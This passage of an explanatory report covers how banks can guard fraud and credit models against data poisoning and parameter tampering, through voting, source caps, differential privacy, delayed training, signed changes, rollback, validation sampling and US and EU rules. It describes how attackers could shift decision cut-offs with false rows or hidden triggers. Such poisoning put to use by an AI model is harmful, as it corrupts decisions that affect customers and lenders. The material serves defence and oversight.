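Because one customer can supply many rows, a bank may prefer to limit the influence of each customer rather than each row. If it assigns all of a customer's payments to the same slice, that customer can change only one vote, however many payments they make. A fraudster who controls thirty accounts, as in the Milan experiment, could still change up to thirty votes.

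A cap on each source's share of the data works in a similar way. If no supplier may provide more than 10% of the loans in any score band, a dishonest supplier could add at most 22 invented loans to the band's 200 real ones. The recorded default rate would fall from 15% to 13.5%, still above the 12% at which the bank refuses applications. The cap would not stop an employee who can add rows under any supplier's name, and the bank would have to discard good data wherever it depends on one broker. The fine-tuning experiments suggest that a limit meant to guard against a trigger should be a number of rows instead of a share.

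Differential privacy, a technique designed to protect personal data, limits how much any one row of training data can affect the model. It adds random noise during training so that adding or removing one row multiplies the probability of any result by at most e^ε, where ε is a small number the bank chooses. For m rows, the factor is at most e^(mε). With ε = 0.1, ten false rows could raise a 1% chance of approving a particular weak applicant to at most 2.7%. With fifty rows, the bound exceeds 100%, so there is no guarantee. The noise also makes the model less accurate.

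A bank can also delay training on new data. If it trains only on payments at least 90 days old, an attack that began more recently cannot have affected the model. By then customers have also reported most of the fraud they will ever report, judging by Ant International's chargebacks. The fraudster in the 5% example could raise the cut-off only about twice in half a year, and complaints would probably correct the labels before that. But the detector would always be three months behind new methods of fraud, and the delay does not help if the account holder is part of the scheme.

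The simplest safeguard is a fixed limit on the payments a model can approve alone, which retraining cannot raise. If a person must approve every payment above €1,500, the model's cut-off has no effect above that amount. In the Milan researchers' tests, training on simulated frauds reduced losses but did not guarantee such a limit.

### Who may change the model

None of these training methods protects a model from someone who edits its parameters afterwards. Protecting against such edits requires controls on people and files. The table shows which of the three access points each control protects.

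| Control | Access point it protects | What can still get past it |
|---|---|---|
| Separate people to build and approve models | Training process, stored model | Collusion, or an approver who does not examine the change |
| Signed and logged parameter changes | Stored model | False rows, or a harmful change that everyone signs |
| Reproducible training | Training process, stored model | False rows, or malicious code used in both runs |
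| Rollback to a trusted version | Stored model, and training data if the bank restores the table too | An attack that began before the oldest saved version |
| Independent validation | All three, as far as its tests reach | A trigger that no test case contains |
| Human review of sampled approvals | All three, through their effect on decisions | Rare cases outside the sample, or convincing forged documents |

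A server can refuse to load a parameter file unless two people have digitally signed it, one from the team that built the model and one from a team that approves it. Each log entry can contain a hash of the previous entry, so if anyone deletes or rewrites an old entry, the hashes no longer match.

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC, 2011), a US bank regulator, said in its guidance on model risk that only approved people should be able to alter computer code and that the bank should log every change for later audit. The Two Sigma case showed that these controls also have to cover every stored number that affects a decision. Approvers have to do more than sign off on a ticket. They can run the old and new versions on the same cases and check which answers change, and for whom.

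Reproducible training means that the same table, code and settings always produce the same model. Levine and Feizi needed this for their proof, so they sorted the rows and fixed the seed, the number from which a program generates its random numbers. A second team can then repeat the training on another machine and compare the two model files, which will differ if someone edited the parameters after training. Small rounding differences between machines can also make the files differ, so the team may have to allow a tolerance. The bank should choose the seed itself, to rule out a backdoor in the random numbers. Where the bank cannot repeat a supplier's training, verified training could in principle replace the second run.

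Rollback fails if the bank deletes old model versions too soon. In the 5% example, if the bank discovers the fraud after 26 retrainings and has kept only the four latest versions, the earliest cut-off it can restore is €3,072. It also has to remove the fraudster's payments from the training table, or the next retraining will bring the problem back.

### Validators and reviewers

The OCC's 2011 guidance recommended that the people who validate a model should generally not be those who build or use it, and should have no stake in the result. It suggested basing validators' pay partly on the quality of their reviews.

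The guidance also recommended testing an adjusted model and the original in parallel against actual outcomes. This would expose a change that makes a loan model worse overall, but it might not have exposed the changes at Two Sigma, which were discovered through a comparison with other models' forecasts.

Human review can catch a bad decision whichever access point the attacker used, but small random samples miss rare cases. Suppose a bank approves 6,000 loans in a month, 30 of them because its model was manipulated. A random sample of 100 approvals has about a 40% chance of including at least one of the 30, and a 95% chance requires a sample of about 600. If a frozen baseline model would have refused 150 of the approved applicants, including all 30, a sample of 14 from that group gives the same 95% chance. Reviewers should also examine some refusals, because the bank never sees whether a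 refused applicant would have repaid.

Staff who deal with customers may notice problems earlier. The OCC advised banks to record and analyse overrides, cases where staff reverse a model's decision. If loan officers keep reversing approvals for one broker's clients, investigators can start with that broker.

### US guidance after April 2026

On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced the 2011 guidance, which the Federal Reserve had issued as SR 11-7 and the OCC as Bulletin 2011-12. The OCC's bulletin *Model Risk Management* (2026) also withdrew separate 1997 guidance on credit-scoring models.

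The new guidance still calls for validation, monitoring and challenge by independent experts, and it mentions conflicts of interest between the people who develop models and those who validate them. But it has no counterpart to the 2011 sentence on who may alter code, and it does not discuss deliberate tampering. It also drops the earlier advice to review every model at least once a year, and instead lets the schedule depend on the model.

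According to the Federal Reserve, the guidance is mainly relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it. They can still act if poor management of model risk leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law. The guidance does not cover generative AI, which produces text or other content, or agentic AI, which carries out tasks.

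The OCC covered those systems in a separate framework for its examiners, which it announced on 4 November 2026 in *Super Intelligence* (2026). (US agencies now use "super intelligence" to mean artificial intelligence, under an executive order published in October.) The framework covers uses such as credit decisions, payments and fraud detection. Legal 500's *Hallucinated Fees And Rates As A Compliance Risk* (2026) reports that the framework's examples place real-time credit decisions in the highest of four risk tiers.

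According to *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework*, a law firm's summary in the National Law Review, the framework names data and model poisoning among its threats but creates no new requirements for banks. In a footnote, the OCC (2026) leaves conventional models under the April guidance, which does not mention poisoning. The framework therefore covers a lender that assesses applicants with a language model, while one that uses gradient-boosted trees remains under the April guidance.

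### Voluntary frameworks from the Treasury and NIST

The US Treasury has addressed poisoning more directly, warning in *Managing Artificial Intelligence Specific Cybersecurity Risks In The Financial Services Sector* that it can occur at any stage of an AI system's development and supply chain. In February 2026, the Treasury announced six resources for the financial sector (Mcarthur, 2026, *US Announces Cybersecurity, AI Risk Management Initiative*).

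One of the U.S. Treasury's AI risk management tools is a framework with 230 control objectives, which adapts NIST's general AI framework to finance. More than 100 financial institutions helped develop it, according to Taft's *AI in the Crosshairs*. JD Supra's *U.S. Treasury Releases AI Risk Management Tools for Financial Institutions* describes its themes, which include the quality and origin of data and the risks of outside suppliers. These two themes correspond to two of the main routes for poisoning. KPMG lists SR 11-7 among the framework's reference texts, so part of the framework's basis was out of date within about two months.

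NIST's taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, the source of several definitions used earlier, is also voluntary. A bank and its supplier can use it as a shared vocabulary in a contract or test plan, for example to specify whether a test assumes an attacker who can change labels or only add rows. The taxonomy lists voting among the possible defences against poisoning. Following it does not certify that a model is safe.

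### The EU's AI Act

The EU has made protection against poisoning a legal duty, but the duty does not yet apply to lenders. Article 15 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to be resilient to attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, providers must take measures to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning and tampering with pretrained components. A bank that builds its own credit model counts as a provider.

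The article also requires developers of systems that keep learning while in use to reduce, as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs. A lending model that learns only from the applicants it accepted has this kind of feedback loop.

The Act classifies the credit scoring of individuals as high-risk, along with risk assessment and pricing for life and health insurance. It excludes systems that detect financial fraud from this category, so the detectors in the Milan experiment would not come under Article 15 as credit models. The high-risk list also leaves out trading models like those at Two Sigma. Because Article 15 refers to unauthorised third parties, it is unclear whether it covers changes made by an employee who has permission to alter a model, but the duty to guard against poisoning applies whoever supplied the false data.

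These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law in force since July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for credit scoring and the other uses on the list, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. As of December 2026, a European lender has about a year before Article 15 applies to its credit model.

### What supervisors are asking about

Supervisors have recently asked banks mainly about AI-assisted hacking and autonomous AI agents. US regulators have asked banks whether they use Chinese-developed models, whether they use agents in cyber defence, and how they would shut an agent down, according to *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (Reuters, in Khaleej Times, 2026). The Bank of England and the European Central Bank have pressed banks to improve their plans for recovering from an attack. The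 same report mentions a hack on South Korean banks in which the attacker probably used two AI tools, according to the security company CrowdStrike.

The OCC's spring 2026 risk report has a similar emphasis. According to Orrick's (2026) summary, it warns of state-backed hackers and organised cybercriminals and mentions a planned request for information on how banks use AI. The OCC's later framework covers poisoning only as one item in a list that also includes prompt injection and leaks of sensitive data.

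Better defences against hackers would also keep intruders away from training tables and parameter files, but they would not stop a customer who makes misleading payments, a supplier who delivers a tampered model, or an employee with permission to edit one. State bank examiners may ask for lists of vendors and records of recent platform changes, according to PYMNTS's *Exam Prep*, because a vendor may have added AI in an ordinary update. An investigator could use the same records to find out when a supplier's model changed.
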